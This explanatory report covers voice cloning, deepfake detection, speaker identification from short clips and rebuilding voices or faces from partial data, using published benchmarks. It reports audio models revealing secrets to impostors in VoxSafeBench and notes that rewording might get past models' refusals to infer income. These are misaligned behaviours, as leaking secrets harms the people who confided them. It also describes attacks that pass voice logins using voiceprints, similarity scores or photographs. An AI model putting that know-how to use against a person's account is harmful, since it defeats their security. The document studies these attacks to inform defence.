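Commercial detectors seem to have improved a great deal since 2024, judging by a leaderboard run by the company Podonos. The leaderboard uses 4,524 short English clips, half real and half from about 25 speech generators, and Podonos keeps the answers private. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (Selvarajan, Verma and Singh, 2026) reproduces the results of 29 October 2026 for 28 detectors, each at its default threshold. The two best made three errors each. Nine of the eleven detectors that anyone can download scored between 48% and 63%, and one of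 them labelled every clip fake.

The commercial products differed widely. Pindrop flagged 6.2% of the real clips as fake and missed 3.7% of the fakes. Hive missed 30.5% of the fakes. Reality Defender flagged 53.7% of the real clips, although an earlier system from the same company had achieved an EER of 5.5% on ASVspoof 5. A default threshold that suits one set of recordings may work badly on another.

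The top scores may not hold up in a call centre. Selvarajan and colleagues work for Neural Defend, the company that made the two winning detectors. Vendors now run the clips through their own software, send Podonos the answers and see their score before deciding whether to publish it, so poor results may never appear. The real clips come from three well-known public collections of read speech, which developers may have used in training. Podonos has released versions of the clips processed to sound like phone calls, but had published no results for them by the end of October.

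### Most alarms are false

Because cloned calls are rare, false alarms are a problem for software as well as for suspicious listeners. Suppose a bank receives 100,000 calls, of which 100 use clones. Its detector catches 95% of the clones and wrongly flags 2% of the genuine calls:

| | Cloned calls | Genuine calls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector raises an alarm | 95 | 1,998 | 2,093 |
| Detector raises no alarm | 5 | 97,902 | 97,907 |
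| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms (4.5%) are correct. If the bank hung up on every flagged caller, it would cut off about 21 genuine customers for each fraudster. If only ten of the calls used clones, about one alarm in 200 would be correct.

Catching more clones would barely change this. A detector that caught every clone but still flagged 2% of genuine calls would raise 100 true alarms and the same 1,998 false ones. Reducing the false alarm rate helps much more. At 0.1%, the rate the best detectors on the Podonos leaderboard achieved, the bank would get about 100 false alarms, and nearly half of all alarms would be correct. At Pindrop's 6.2%, it would get almost 6,200 false alarms.

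It is therefore more reasonable for the bank to respond to an alarm with an extra check than to refuse the caller. If each check takes a minute, the 2,093 alarms in the example would take about 35 hours of staff time. The five clones that raise no alarm would still have to match Anna's voiceprint, but the bank should not count on that to stop them, because the clones realistic enough to get past the detector may well be the ones that match best.

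### Who still accepts a voice in late 2026

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025 that AI had "fully defeated" voiceprint authentication. *Sam Altman Says AI Has ‘Defeated’ Bank Voice ID Protections* (PYMNTS) reports that he was terrified that some financial institutions apparently still accepted it. Many still did more than a year later. Lloyds and Services Australia were offering voice verification in November 2026. The trade publication PLANADVISER lists TIAA, Transamerica, Fidelity, Schwab and Empower among the US retirement companies using voice-based tools to verify customers, and *When Voice Is No Longer Proof* (Shearman, 2026) also mentions the British tax authority, HMRC.

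Their own descriptions show how much they let a voice do:

| Institution | Offered as of | What the voice replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Services Australia | November 2026 | PIN and security questions |
| Lloyds Bank | November 2026 | Extra security information |
| HSBC | July 2026 | Telephone security number |
| Australian Taxation Office | July 2026 | Some use of passwords, PINs and security questions |
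| Charles Schwab | May 2026 | A spoken phrase gives access to the account |

At most of these institutions, a caller whose voice matches apparently needs little more than an account or customer number. Fidelity, which was also still enrolling customers in July 2026, tells them that their voiceprint is encrypted, works only with its own system and cannot be duplicated. These safeguards do not stop a fraudster who has a recording of the customer.

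Suppliers made the clearest withdrawals from voice verification. Amazon stopped accepting new customers for its call-centre service in May 2025 and set 20 May 2026 as the end of support, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop*. Google has also left the market. Microsoft has been moving away from Gatekeeper, a product it acquired in 2022 with the speech company Nuance, which then held 80% to 90% of the market. CX Today's *AWS & Google Have Left the Voice Biometrics Market, Microsoft Is Retreating* attributes low demand to costs and privacy law, and describes voice verification as a marginal product for all three companies. Their departures are therefore weak evidence that cloning made voice verification unworkable.

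Microsoft has since returned with a different product. Its *Dynamics 365 Contact Center* (2026) announced voice verification for call centres from 15 September 2026, with optional one-time passwords and knowledge questions.

Some banks still use voice verification but rely on it less. American Banker reported in *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better* (2025) that banks were working on combining a voice match with a PIN or a security question. In its survey of 125 executives at banks, credit unions and payment companies, a third had experienced deepfake attacks and changed their procedures, while 20% had no formal plan. The survey covered deepfakes in general, so it doesn't show how many had changed their voice checks. Charles Schwab had already warned in its *Introduction to Voice ID Service* (2014) that riskier transactions might also require a PIN.

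### The case for keeping voice as one factor

The best argument for a voice check is that the usual alternatives are weak as well. Fraudsters can steal or guess security answers and PINs, often from data that has already leaked, and customers forget them. HSBC UK (2021) reported that its system, then used by 2.8 million active customers, had prevented almost £249 million of attempted telephone fraud in a year. The figure is the bank's own and predates cheap, convincing cloning, but it suggests that many telephone fraudsters had only stolen personal details and their own voices. A voice check still stops those who have not started using cloned voices.

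Shearman points out that voice verification also gives access to people with little digital experience or complex accessibility needs, who would suffer most if institutions withdrew it. But in the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5929733*, a customer of the British bank first direct complained that its voice recognition struggled with regional accents. The bank told him it could not deal with his complaint because it could not verify him. The ombudsman's investigator did not recommend upholding the complaint.

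Whether a voice check adds security depends on how the bank combines it with other checks. Suppose a fraudster's clone passes the voice check 56% of the time, and the fraudster independently has a 10% chance of knowing Anna's PIN. The fraudster gets in 5.6% of the time if the bank requires both, and about 60% of the time if it accepts either.

Many systems are close to the second arrangement because a caller with a cold or a bad line fails the voice check, so the bank has to offer another way in. Lloyds uses security questions or a password. A fraudster can then attack whichever route is easier. A bank that wants the full benefit has to ask for a second factor, at least before money moves, even when the voice matches, and make its fallback for failed voice checks just as strict. Customers would lose some of the convenience that persuaded banks to adopt voice verification.

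## Identifying a speaker from a snippet

Unlike a fraudster who attacks a bank's voice check and already knows whose voice to copy, the stranger who found Anna's five-second greeting has to work out who is speaking. One way is to compute a voiceprint from the greeting and compare it with named recordings. The other is to estimate the speaker's traits, such as gender, age and accent, from the sound until only a few people fit.

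Voiceprint matching works only if the stranger has a named recording of Anna, perhaps one of her videos. Attribute inference can work without one, because a staff page or a social media profile may give her age, job and home country. But many people share an age and a job, and software often guesses both wrong.

### Why long lists produce wrong names

Suppose a program has a false match rate of 0.1%. A search for Anna among a million named voices would return about 1,000 wrong matches. But suppose the greeting came from a phone number at a hospital with 2,000 employees, and the stranger has a named recording of each one. The same program would return about two wrong matches. If it also recognised Anna, the stranger would have about three names and could listen to all three recordings.

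If every comparison with a wrong person carries the same independent risk f, the chance of at least one false match in a search through N wrong people is:

1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

With a false match rate of 0.1%, the chance of at least one false match is 6% for 60 people, 86% for 2,000 and practically 100% for a million. To keep that chance at 1%, the program would need a false match rate of about one in 200,000 for the hospital's 2,000 people and one in 100 million for the list of a million.

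In practice the risks are not independent, so the errors grow somewhat more slowly. *VoxWatch* (Peri, Sadjadi and Garcia-Romero, 2023) measured them with lists of between 5 and 1,210 celebrities, similar to the lists banks use to recognise known fraudsters who call again. The software compared five-second clips with 30 seconds of speech from each listed person. The researchers set the threshold so that the software missed 5% of the clips from people on the list. At that setting, a freely available system falsely matched 2.4% of the clips from people not on the list when the list had 50 names, and 16.1% when it had 500.

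The formula predicts a rise from 2.4% to about 22%. The difference probably arises because some outsiders resemble many people on a list while others resemble none, so false matches cluster on the same clips. A stronger system in the experiment had a false alarm rate of 3.7% even with 1,210 names.

A list the stranger has narrowed down may also be harder to search than its length suggests. Two thousand hospital employees from one region have more similar accents than 2,000 people from around the world, so the false match rate among them would probably be higher.

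### When the speaker may not be on the list

Researchers distinguish closed-set identification, where the speaker is certainly on the list of candidates, from open-set identification, where the speaker may be missing. In a closed set, the software can pick the most similar voice, but in an open set it also has to check whether that voice is similar enough to be a match.

Vestman and colleagues searched recordings of 7,365 celebrities for the voices most like those of six Finnish volunteers. The software returned a closest match for every volunteer, although none of them was a celebrity. Anyone who relied on the top match to identify the volunteers would have misidentified all six.

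A second program is only a partial check on a wrong match. Vestman and colleagues found that similarity scores carried over well from one recognition system to another, so if one program mistakes two voices for each other, the next may too. But different systems don't make all the same errors. When Peri and colleagues averaged the scores of two strong systems, they got 44% fewer false alarms on the longest list than with the better system alone.

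### How often software finds the right person

The closest test to Anna's greeting comes from Lin, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *VoxBlink2*. They used YouTube clips from a collection in which the average clip lasts about five seconds, and tested lists of 60, 600 and 6,000 people. In the open-set test, they set the threshold so that 1% of the clips from people who were not on the list produced a false match. In the closed-set test, the software always named the most similar voice:

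| People on the list | Open set, one reference clip per person | Open set, five reference clips | Closed set, one reference clip | Closed set, five reference clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 93.4% | 98.0% | 98.1% | 99.1% |
| 600 | 83.0% | 94.9% | 94.4% | 98.2% |
| 6,000 | 66.4% | 87.1% | 88.1% | 96.7% |

The closed-set results are the most worrying for Anna. If the stranger knows that the speaker is one of 6,000 people and has one short recording of each, the most similar voice belongs to the right person 88% of the time. Someone who steals a company's recordings and its customer list could be in that position.

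In the open-set test, the software performed poorly on the long list under a stricter limit on false matches. With false matches limited to 0.1% of outside clips, it found the right person among 6,000 only 21% of the time. Using five reference clips instead of one raised this only to 25%. Mistakes in the data may partly explain why the extra clips helped surprisingly little. Lin and colleagues manually checked 50 speakers in the older collection from which they drew the test and found that the labels were only 72% accurate. If one person appears under two accounts, a correct match between them is counted as a false match. However, the researchers used a cleaned version of that collection, so this explanation is uncertain.

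The figures probably understate what newer software can do. The system in this test had an equal error rate (EER) of 1.02% on the standard VoxCeleb benchmark, compared with 0.12% for the best system of 2025. But each person's clips came from their own YouTube uploads, so a shared microphone or room may have made them easier to match, whereas the stranger would have to compare a voicemail greeting with a video.

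### Meetings, noise and shared microphones

*Using the enrollment gallery as evidence* (Heo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that labels each stretch of speech in a meeting with the speaker's name. In recordings of Korean meetings, the system had to choose among 53 people or decide that the speaker was none of them. With false alarms at 1%, the standard system named 81.6% of the stretches correctly, and the paper's improved version named 85.3%. On a second collection, made from audiobooks with 150 readers, the figures were 87.9% and 91.1%. Results were worse for the meetings even though there were fewer people to choose from, presumably because real meetings are harder to analyse than people reading aloud.

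These results would not carry over to a single snippet. Many of the stretches were too short to give a reliable score, so the system grouped those that seemed to come from the same voice and combined their scores. Anna's greeting is one short recording, so there are no other scores to combine with its own. Peri and colleagues also found that longer clips gave better results, with little further gain beyond about 30 seconds.

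Shared recording conditions can cause wrong matches. Heo and colleagues found that two recordings scored as more similar when they came from the same or similar sessions. If Anna's colleague recorded a named message on the same office phone, some of the similarity between the two recordings would come from the phone.

A common way to correct similarity scores is to compare each person's recordings with a large group of other voices. When Heo and colleagues used the other people on the list as this group, three standard corrections reduced accuracy in the meetings from 81.6% to between 42% and 48%. Several people had supplied their reference speech in the same meeting, which made their voices seem alike, so the corrections wrongly lowered their scores in every other meeting.

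The improved version instead uses the whole pattern of scores. Speech from a listed person should score high for that person and low for nearly everyone else. If the score is high only because of a shared microphone, many other listed people tend to score high as well, and the system lowers its confidence. It also checks whether the new speech resembles the other listed people in the same way as the candidate's reference recordings do.

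None of these experiments varied background noise separately, so they do not show how much noise from a street or a loud café would reduce accuracy. But judging by Carbonneau and colleagues' tests with added noise, a search would probably miss the right speaker if the noise was as loud as the speech.

### Can a chatbot recognise a voice?

Audio language models, which are chatbots that accept sound as well as text, are much worse at matching voices than specialised software. *SpeakerCard-1M* (2026) cites equal error rates of between 22% and 45% for these models on standard tests, where guessing gives 50%.

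*VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a related ability. A model heard a person share a secret, then heard a question about it from the same person or someone else, and was supposed to answer only the person who had shared it. Google's Gemini 3 Pro made the right decision 77.2% of the time in English, but revealed the secret to about 36% of the impostors. Most of the openly available models were right about half the time, no better than guessing. A model could detect a different voice and answer anyway, so the results do not measure recognition alone. Specialised software is free, so somebody who wants to match Anna's greeting has little reason to ask a chatbot.

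### What software can infer from the sound alone

Chatbots are more useful for attribute inference because users can ask about any attribute without training software for each one. In *HearSay Benchmark*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested 13 audio language models on 22,064 clips, mostly from public lectures. They asked about eight attributes and told the models to judge by the sound of the voice, not the words. Another language model marked the answers and counted refusals as wrong.

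The table compares the results with chance, assuming that the paper's examples include every category and that all categories are equally common. The paper classifies nine of the models as open and four as closed.

| Attribute | Chance | Correct, average of open models | Correct, best of all 13 models | Refusals, open models | Refusals, closed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50% | 92.9% | 96.4% | 0.6% | 16.6% |
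| Accent | 14% | 25.9% | 54.1% | 0.1% | 17.8% |
| Age group | 25% | 30.5% | 50.3% | 0.8% | 8.5% |
| Weight category | 25% | 25.0% | 43.8% | 11.5% | 36.4% |
| Health | 50% | 42.9% | 49.6% | 10.2% | 11.4% |
| Social class | 33% | 26.6% | 47.2% | 4.9% | 17.9% |
| Income | 33% | 25.9% | 61.2% | 20.1% | 51.1% |
| Education | 25% | 14.5% | 58.3% | 5.3% | 28.8% |

On average, the open models did much better than chance on gender, clearly better on accent and slightly better on age. They did no better than chance on the other five attributes. Refusals partly explain this. Without them, the average for income would be roughly 32%, about chance. The health results are weak evidence about speech because the clips contained sounds such as coughs, sighs and laughter.

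Some of the best scores are weak evidence, because a model can beat chance without using anything relevant in the audio. MERaLiON was right about income 51.7% of the time, the second-best result, but when Wang, Lin and colleagues gave it empty audio, it chose each income category about as often as it did with real recordings. It could have scored so well if about half the clips came from one income group and it usually chose that group. The researchers describe their categories as well balanced, which is hard to reconcile with this result. Qwen3-Omni-Flash, the best model on income and education, changed its answers substantially when given real speech, so its scores are better evidence.

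Asking Qwen3-Omni-Flash to reason step by step raised its accuracy by 22.1 percentage points on accent and 10.8 points on income, but the same request lowered Kimi-Audio's accuracy on income by 13.7 points.

Specialised software is still better than the models tested in HearSay at inferring the attributes that a voice reveals most clearly. Marmor and colleagues' system was off by an average of 6.3 years when estimating age, while the best model in HearSay chose the right one of four age groups only half the time.

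### Refusing to guess

Some companies have trained their models not to answer such questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o-Audio refused every question about weight, 94% of those about income and 63% of those about gender. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 61% of the questions about income but fewer than 2% of those about gender.

Refusals can hide what a model can do. Gemini 2.5 Pro was correct about income in 34.6% of all cases, which looks like chance, but it refused 46.3% of the questions. When it did answer, it was correct about 64% of the time. Someone who found a wording the model accepted might get answers that accurate, although the model may have refused mainly the difficult cases.

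Wang, Lin and colleagues also instructed six models to respect privacy and avoid speculation. The average refusal rate rose from 28% to nearly 100% for income, but stayed below 1% for gender. The instruction doesn't protect people from anyone who runs an open model on their own computer, because that user can leave it out.

Newer models do not refuse much more often. Wang, Liu and colleagues asked eight models about five sensitive attributes, using clips from HearSay. GPT-4o-Audio refused 44.7% of the time, while two open models, Mimo-Audio and Qwen3-Omni, refused less than 0.3% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash was right about income in 51.7% of cases, where chance would give 33.3%. MERaLiON got the same score in the original test while apparently ignoring the audio. The score is therefore only weak evidence that Gemini 3 Flash can infer income from a voice, although the two tests did not use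 exactly the same clips.

### Clues from words and background sounds

A real snippet also contains words and background sounds. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Man Behind the Sound*, built a system called Gifts that uses all of them. It combines an audio model, which can hear the recording, with a language model, which knows more about the world but cannot hear. It works in five steps:

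1. The language model reads a transcript and a description of the sounds, then tells the audio model what to listen for.
2. The audio model guesses an attribute, such as social class.
3. The language model writes short questions about clues that would support the guess, and the audio model answers each with "true", "false" or "uncertain".
4. The language model judges whether the guess is reasonable. If it is not, the audio model guesses again, and the language model picks the better of the two guesses.
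5. The language model combines the results from all recordings of the same person.

The researchers tested Gifts on a collection called AP², with labels for 12 attributes, including occupation, marital status and personality. The collection covers 80 invented people, each created by combining at least six clips from unrelated public sources, and 40 characters from recent American television dramas. On the invented people, Gifts averaged 86.7 out of 100, compared with 76.9 for the best audio model working alone.

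For age, income and social class, these scores measure how close the guess was, so an estimate of 40 for a 50-year-old would score about 80. For accent, occupation and personality, another language model graded how similar the guess was to the right answer. The scores are therefore not percentages of correct answers, and high scores are easier to reach than in HearSay.

The collection also makes the task easier than it would be in real life. The researchers chose many clips because they sounded typical of an attribute, so the test partly measures whether software recognises the same clichés as the researchers. Scriptwriters and actors likewise make a character's job and class easy to recognise, whereas a real teacher's voicemail greeting may give no hint of their job.

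Language models that received only transcripts and descriptions of the sounds averaged 68 to 70, so much of the information did not come from the voice. The best of them scored 83.5 on income, only four points below Gifts. On accent, where the sound matters most, the text-only models scored at most 39, compared with 79 for Gifts.

Gifts also did better than people. Fifty well-educated volunteers, who could use search engines and chatbots, listened to clips of three of the invented people. They averaged 67.3 and took about 35 minutes, whereas Gifts scored 89.8 in about eight minutes. Three invented people are too few to establish how large the advantage is, but the speed matters to anyone who wants to profile thousands of recordings.

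A speaker's choice of words can also help with matching. *SPARC* (2026) tested whether language models could match speakers using only transcripts. When the topics differed, GPT-5-mini had an EER of 28.5% with 200 words from the unknown speaker and 35.0% with 50 words (about 20 seconds of speech). That is far worse than comparing voiceprints, but better than guessing. Anna's greeting has perhaps a dozen words, most of them common to all greetings.

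### How four facts can single a person out

Singling out means isolating one person in a dataset, even without knowing the person's name. It happens when nobody else in the dataset has the same combination of attributes. People who share a combination form an anonymity set of size k, so a person who is singled out has k = 1.

Rahman, Larson and Tejedor-Garcia (2026), in *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective*, measured anonymity sets among 72 celebrities from the VoxCeleb2 collection, based on gender, three age groups, 29 accents and six types of profession. They took most of this information from Wikipedia and used nationality as a proxy for accent. They then trained software to infer the same four attributes from voiceprints and used about 340 clips of each person.

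| People who share the same four attributes | Celebrities in this position, by their true attributes | Celebrities in this position, by inferred attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody else (k = 1) | 38.9% | 31.9% |
| At most one other person (k < 3) | 55.6% | 43.1% |
| At most three others (k < 5) | 65.3% | 68.1% |
| At most eight others (k < 10) | 72.2% | 80.6% |

Of the 72 celebrities, 28 were unique by their true attributes and 23 by their inferred ones. The software's mistakes therefore made fewer people unique, but also moved some people from large groups into smaller ones. Rahman and colleagues regard k = 5 as the lowest acceptable level of protection, and slightly more people fell below it with inferred attributes than with true ones.

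With only one clip per person, the software got gender right 99% of the time, age group 76%, accent 64% and profession 53%. The result for age is only a little better than the 71% that random guesses would achieve if they followed the frequencies of the age groups. On average over ten selections of clips, as many people had a unique combination of predicted attributes as had a unique combination of true ones, although the share varied widely between selections.

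A description can be unique to one speaker in a dataset without revealing who she is. If software wrongly describes a speaker as a Scottish politician in her thirties, she may be the only person in the dataset with that description, but someone who uses it to look for her will not find her.

### From a profile to a name

Rahman and colleagues therefore also simulated an attacker who tries to name each speaker. The attacker infers the four attributes from one clip and looks for celebrities who match on all four. If several match, the attacker picks one at random. In one version of the test, the attacker knows the celebrities' true attributes, as if from a biography. In the other, the attacker infers them from many recordings labeled with the celebrities' names.

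The researchers also tried clips that four methods of speaker anonymisation had altered. The attacker's software had trained only on unaltered speech. The table gives the share of speakers whom the attacker failed to name:

| Clip of the unknown speaker | Compared with true attributes | Compared with attributes inferred from named recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 72% | 67% |
| Anonymised (McAdams) | 76% | 78% |
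| Anonymised (STTTS) | 62% | 82% |
| Anonymised (NAC) | 70% | 71% |
| Anonymised (ASRBN) | 58% | 82% |

With the original speech, the attacker correctly named 28% of the speakers using their true attributes and 33% using inferred ones. Picking a celebrity at random would succeed 1.4% of the time. Four rough guesses about a speaker's attributes from a single clip improved the attacker's chances about twentyfold, though two out of three attempts still failed.

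Two of the results for anonymised speech are hard to believe. With the STTTS method, the attacker apparently named 38% of the speakers by comparing profiles with their true attributes, but the software got the profession right for only 26% of these clips. A profile with the wrong profession cannot exactly match the true one, so the attacker should have named at most 26%. Similarly, with ASRBN the attacker apparently named 42% of the speakers, although the software got the age group right only 36% of the time. The calculation may have left out speakers whose profile matched nobody, which would make the attacks look more successful. These two figures do not show that anonymised speech is easier to identify than the original.

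### Why a wrong guess can still identify someone

The attacker did slightly better with inferred attributes than with true ones because the software tends to make the same mistake about the same voice. Suppose Anna is a 45-year-old Irish teacher, and the software classifies the speaker in the greeting as a Scottish politician in her thirties. The stranger can't match this profile to written facts about Anna. But if the software makes the same mistakes about a video labelled with her name, the two profiles match, and this identifies her if nobody else has the same profile.

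The software computes the attributes from voiceprints, so similar voiceprints tend to produce the same errors. A profile that is consistently wrong therefore works like a crude voiceprint with only four entries. If the errors were random, the greeting and the video would usually get different profiles. If the software gave everyone the same profile, the attacker would have to pick at random and would fail 98.6% of the time.

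The evidence that repeated errors matter in practice is modest. The difference between 72% and 67% is about four of the 72 speakers, and the results varied by three or four percentage points between selections of clips. Somebody with a named recording of Anna would also do much better by comparing the voiceprints directly. Repeated errors matter more to people who have only the inferred attributes, for example because a company deleted the audio but kept a table of its customers' estimated ages and accents.

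### What 72 celebrities cannot show

The number of possible profiles limits what this experiment can establish. Two genders, three age groups, 29 accents and six types of profession allow 1,044 combinations, so many of the 72 people were bound to have a unique one. In a city of a million people, each combination would describe about 960 people on average, and common ones would describe more.

Rahman and colleagues consider 72 people sufficient because earlier research found that people can be unique even in very large datasets. But some of that research used long lists of precise facts, such as credit card records, so it doesn't show that four rough facts can isolate someone.

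Celebrities also differ from the people in most sets of recordings. Callers to a local clinic, for example, have far fewer nationalities, so accent would distinguish them less well. The researchers could use only the 72 of the 118 speakers in the original test set whose attributes they could find. Most people have no Wikipedia page, although an employer's website may provide similar facts.

### Combining a voice with other facts

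Attributes are more dangerous when the stranger already has a short list of candidates. Suppose the stranger has no recordings of the 2,000 hospital employees, but their web pages give their names, ages, jobs and home countries. If half of them are women, a quarter of the women are in Anna's age group and 4% of those share her accent, only ten people remain.

Each step can also remove Anna by mistake. If the software is as accurate as it was on single clips in Rahman and colleagues' experiment, and its errors are independent, she has a 0.99 × 0.76 × 0.64, or about 48%, chance of staying on the list after all three steps. Filtering by type of profession as well would shorten the list further but reduce this chance to about 26%. A careful stranger would filter only by gender, which software rarely gets wrong, and use the other attributes to rank the remaining names.

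If the stranger does have named recordings, attributes inferred from the voice add little. A voiceprint already reflects gender and, in part, accent, so most of the false matches for Anna would be women who sound like her. Facts from outside the recording help much more because they do not depend on the voice. The hospital's phone number reduced a million candidates to 2,000 before any software had analysed the greeting. With the calls that Neon exposed, the phone numbers alone might have been enough to identify the speakers.

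## Rebuilding a voice or a face from partial data

A company that deletes Anna's recordings but keeps her voiceprint still holds enough to recreate something close to her voice. Researchers have generated speech from voiceprints, voices from photographs and faces from voices. These are forms of identity reconstruction, which means using partial audio or derived data to identify a speaker or recreate their voice or appearance. The result may resemble Anna herself or only a typical woman of her age and ancestry, in which case it would fit thousands of other women equally well.

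### Speech from a stored voiceprint

Nobody can turn a voiceprint back into the exact recording it came from. Three seconds of speech at a common sampling rate is 48,000 numbers, and a voiceprint of 512 numbers can't store the words or most of the other detail. But a fraudster doesn't need the original recording, because many different recordings produce nearly the same voiceprint, and any of them could pass a check that compares only voiceprints.

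In *Scores Know Bob's Voice*, Hwang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a text-to-speech system to produce such recordings. They computed voiceprints from public recordings, had the system speak a stock sentence in a voice based on each one, and computed a new voiceprint from the result. They adjusted the system until the two voiceprints matched. A second training goal kept the similarities between different speakers unchanged, which made the speech more likely to pass other companies' software.

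The rebuilt speech had an average similarity of 0.84 to the original when measured with the software that had computed the voiceprints. That software's threshold at its equal error rate (EER) was about 0.42, so practically all of the rebuilt speech would have passed. Pairs of real recordings of the same person had an average similarity of 0.65. The rebuilt speech scored higher because the system that generated it had been trained specifically to match the voiceprint.

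The tests on other verification systems began with less than a stolen voiceprint. Some systems report a similarity score as well as a decision, and each score shows how close the enrolled voice is to a known recording. Hwang and colleagues used 50 such scores to estimate the voiceprint, then generated one recording from the estimate:

| Verification system | EER with human impostors | Rebuilt speech accepted, EER threshold | Rebuilt speech accepted, stricter threshold |
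|---|---|---|---|
| ReDimNet, small | 1.54% | 91.7% | 59.8% |
| ReDimNet, medium | 1.31% | 85.5% | 44.3% |
| SimAM-ResNet34 | 1.16% | 76.2% | 34.5% |
| TitaNet-Large | 0.82% | 68.5% | 17.0% |
| SimAM-ResNet100 | 0.76% | 62.2% | 19.9% |

The systems that were better at telling people apart generally accepted less of the rebuilt speech, but even the best accepted most of it at the looser threshold. When the attacker could keep adjusting the speech after each score, all five systems eventually accepted it for all 100 target recordings. This took about 300 scores on average at the looser threshold and 800 at the stricter one.

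The estimated voiceprints were crude, with a similarity of only about 0.31 to the true ones. Hwang and colleagues do not have a full explanation for why the speech still passed, but they think it did because their system was trained only on real voices and so turned a distorted voiceprint into the nearest plausible voice.

The tests used only openly available systems, and the two vendors the researchers asked did not give permission to test their products. The success rates were measured by software, not listeners, so they do not show that Anna's father would recognise the voice. A spoofing detector flagged 12.6% of the rebuilt speech, compared with 8.1% of genuine recordings and 55.9% of speech from the text-to-speech system before the extra training. The detector was trained on fakes from 2019, and a current one might do better.

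An earlier paper, *Voxstructor* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2021), found that speech rebuilt from a voiceprint passed about as often as speech cloned from a recording. The same method almost never worked in Hwang and colleagues' tests, but they had to recreate part of it themselves. Its output was barely more similar to the target speaker than a stranger's voice would be, so their version may have caused the failure. Lu and colleagues also found that rebuilt speech passed more often against the recording behind the voiceprint than against another recording of the same person, which makes a stolen voiceprint most dangerous to the account it was stolen from.

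According to *Supervised and Unsupervised Alignments for Spoofing Behavioral Biometrics* (2024), most attacks that rebuild a voice from a stolen voiceprint, which is a list of numbers, assume that the attacker can also run the software that computed it. The software can also leak voices without a stored voiceprint. *Introducing Model Inversion Attacks on Automatic Speaker Recognition* (2023) describes using a recognition network to generate speech approximating the voices of people whose recordings were used to train it. The method produces a kind of average of each person's recordings.

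### A voice from a photograph

In the next kind of attack, the fraudster has no voice data. *Can I Hear Your Face?* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) presented Foice, which generates a voice from one photograph. A fraudster would need only Anna's picture from the hospital's staff page.

Foice divides a voiceprint into two parts. The first is related to the face, because sex, age, bone structure and mouth shape affect both how people look and how they sound. The second depends on anatomy that a photograph does not show, such as the larynx and the nasal cavity. Foice estimates the first part from the photograph and fills in the second with random but plausible values. Repeating the random step produces many candidate voices, which the attacker plays to the verification system one after another.

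Jiang and colleagues tested this on ten volunteers who used voice login on WeChat, a messaging app. About 30% of the recordings generated for each volunteer passed, and the attack eventually got into all ten accounts. WeChat did not limit failed attempts. If each recording had an independent 30% chance of passing, an attacker would get in 66% of the time with three attempts and 97% of the time with ten, so a limit of three would help but most attacks would still succeed.

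Foice guesses much of what distinguishes Anna's voice from those of similar women, and the attack succeeds when one of the guesses is close enough. Its success therefore does not show that her face reveals her individual voice. To measure what her own face contributes, a researcher would have to compare these voices with ones generated from photographs of other women of her age and ancestry. If both sets passed equally often, her photograph would have contributed only general traits such as her sex, age and ancestry.

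Photographs may be more useful when combined with a recording. Jiang and colleagues report that combining Foice with ordinary voice cloning tripled the cloning attack's success.

Later research on generating voices from faces has mostly tried to make the voice suit the face. *Progressive Facial Granularity Aggregation with Bilateral Attribute-based Enhancement for Face-to-Speech Synthesis* (2025) found that earlier systems often produced voices that sounded too young or too old for the person, so they did not reliably get even the general type of voice right. *Vclip* (2026) separately measures how well a generated voice suits the face and how similar it is to the person's real voice. A typical voice could do well on the first measure. Only the second tests for likeness to the individual, and even there a voice of the right sex and age would have an advantage over a random one.

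Foice's speech was also hard for spoofing detectors to recognise. *Can Current Detectors Catch Face-to-Voice Deepfake Attacks?* (Nguyen, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) tested four detectors and measured equal error rates (EERs) between 16% and 57%. After further training on Foice's speech, three of them had EERs below 0.5% and the fourth 15%. But the accuracy of one of those three on speech from another generator fell from 38.7% to 3.9%.

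Nguyen and colleagues attribute the detectors' initial failures partly to Foice working from a face, which they think leaves fewer of the usual traces. But Foice still produces its sound with a conventional speech synthesiser, and detectors often fail on generators missing from their training data. The large improvement after retraining suggests that the detectors failed mainly because they had not been trained on Foice.

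### A face from a voice

Conversely, the stranger who found Anna's voicemail greeting might try to generate a picture of her from it. The best-known system for this is *Speech2Face* (Oh, Freeman and colleagues, 2019), trained on millions of clips from YouTube videos. It takes up to six seconds of speech and predicts the list of numbers that face recognition software would compute from the speaker's photograph. A second network turns those numbers into a front-facing portrait with a neutral expression.

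A commercial face classifier assigned the same sex to the portrait and the speaker's real photograph 94% of the time. Age also matched fairly well, but ancestry matched mainly for the groups most common in the training videos.

Oh and colleagues say that the system produces average-looking faces and cannot recover a speaker's true identity. Its mistakes support this. It sometimes gave female features to boys with high-pitched voices. It also gave one Asian man different faces depending on whether he spoke English or Chinese, so it must have been responding to the language or accent.

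Some measurements do suggest a link to individual features. The ratio of nose width to height had the strongest correlation between portraits generated from speech and portraits generated from photographs, at 0.38, which accounts for about 14% of the variation between people. Nose shape also differs on average by sex and ancestry, so the software could have achieved some or all of this correlation by correctly inferring the speaker's sex or ancestry.

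In the most direct test, Oh and colleagues used the numbers predicted from a voice to search a collection of photographs for the speaker's real face. With six seconds of speech, the right face came first 10.9% of the time and was among the top ten 45.8% of the time. The paper describes a collection of 5,000 faces, for which a random first guess would be correct 0.02% of the time, but it gives that chance as 1%, which would be right for a collection of 100.

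What the result means depends on the size of the collection. Suppose the software could infer only sex, rough age and ancestry, and these matched a tenth of the faces. In a collection of 100, it would choose among ten people and be right 10% of the time, close to the reported 10.9%. In a collection of 5,000, it would choose among 500 and be right only 0.2% of the time, so a 10.9% success rate would mean that it had inferred a great deal about the individual face from the voice. The average-looking portraits and weak correlations fit the smaller collection better, but the paper does not settle the question.

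*Reconstructing faces from voices* (2019) reached a similar result with a different kind of image generator. The generated faces were recognisably different from the speakers' own, though they generally matched in sex and ethnicity. Different clips of one speaker also tended to produce similar faces, and that consistency could make a portrait seem trustworthy even when it is wrong.

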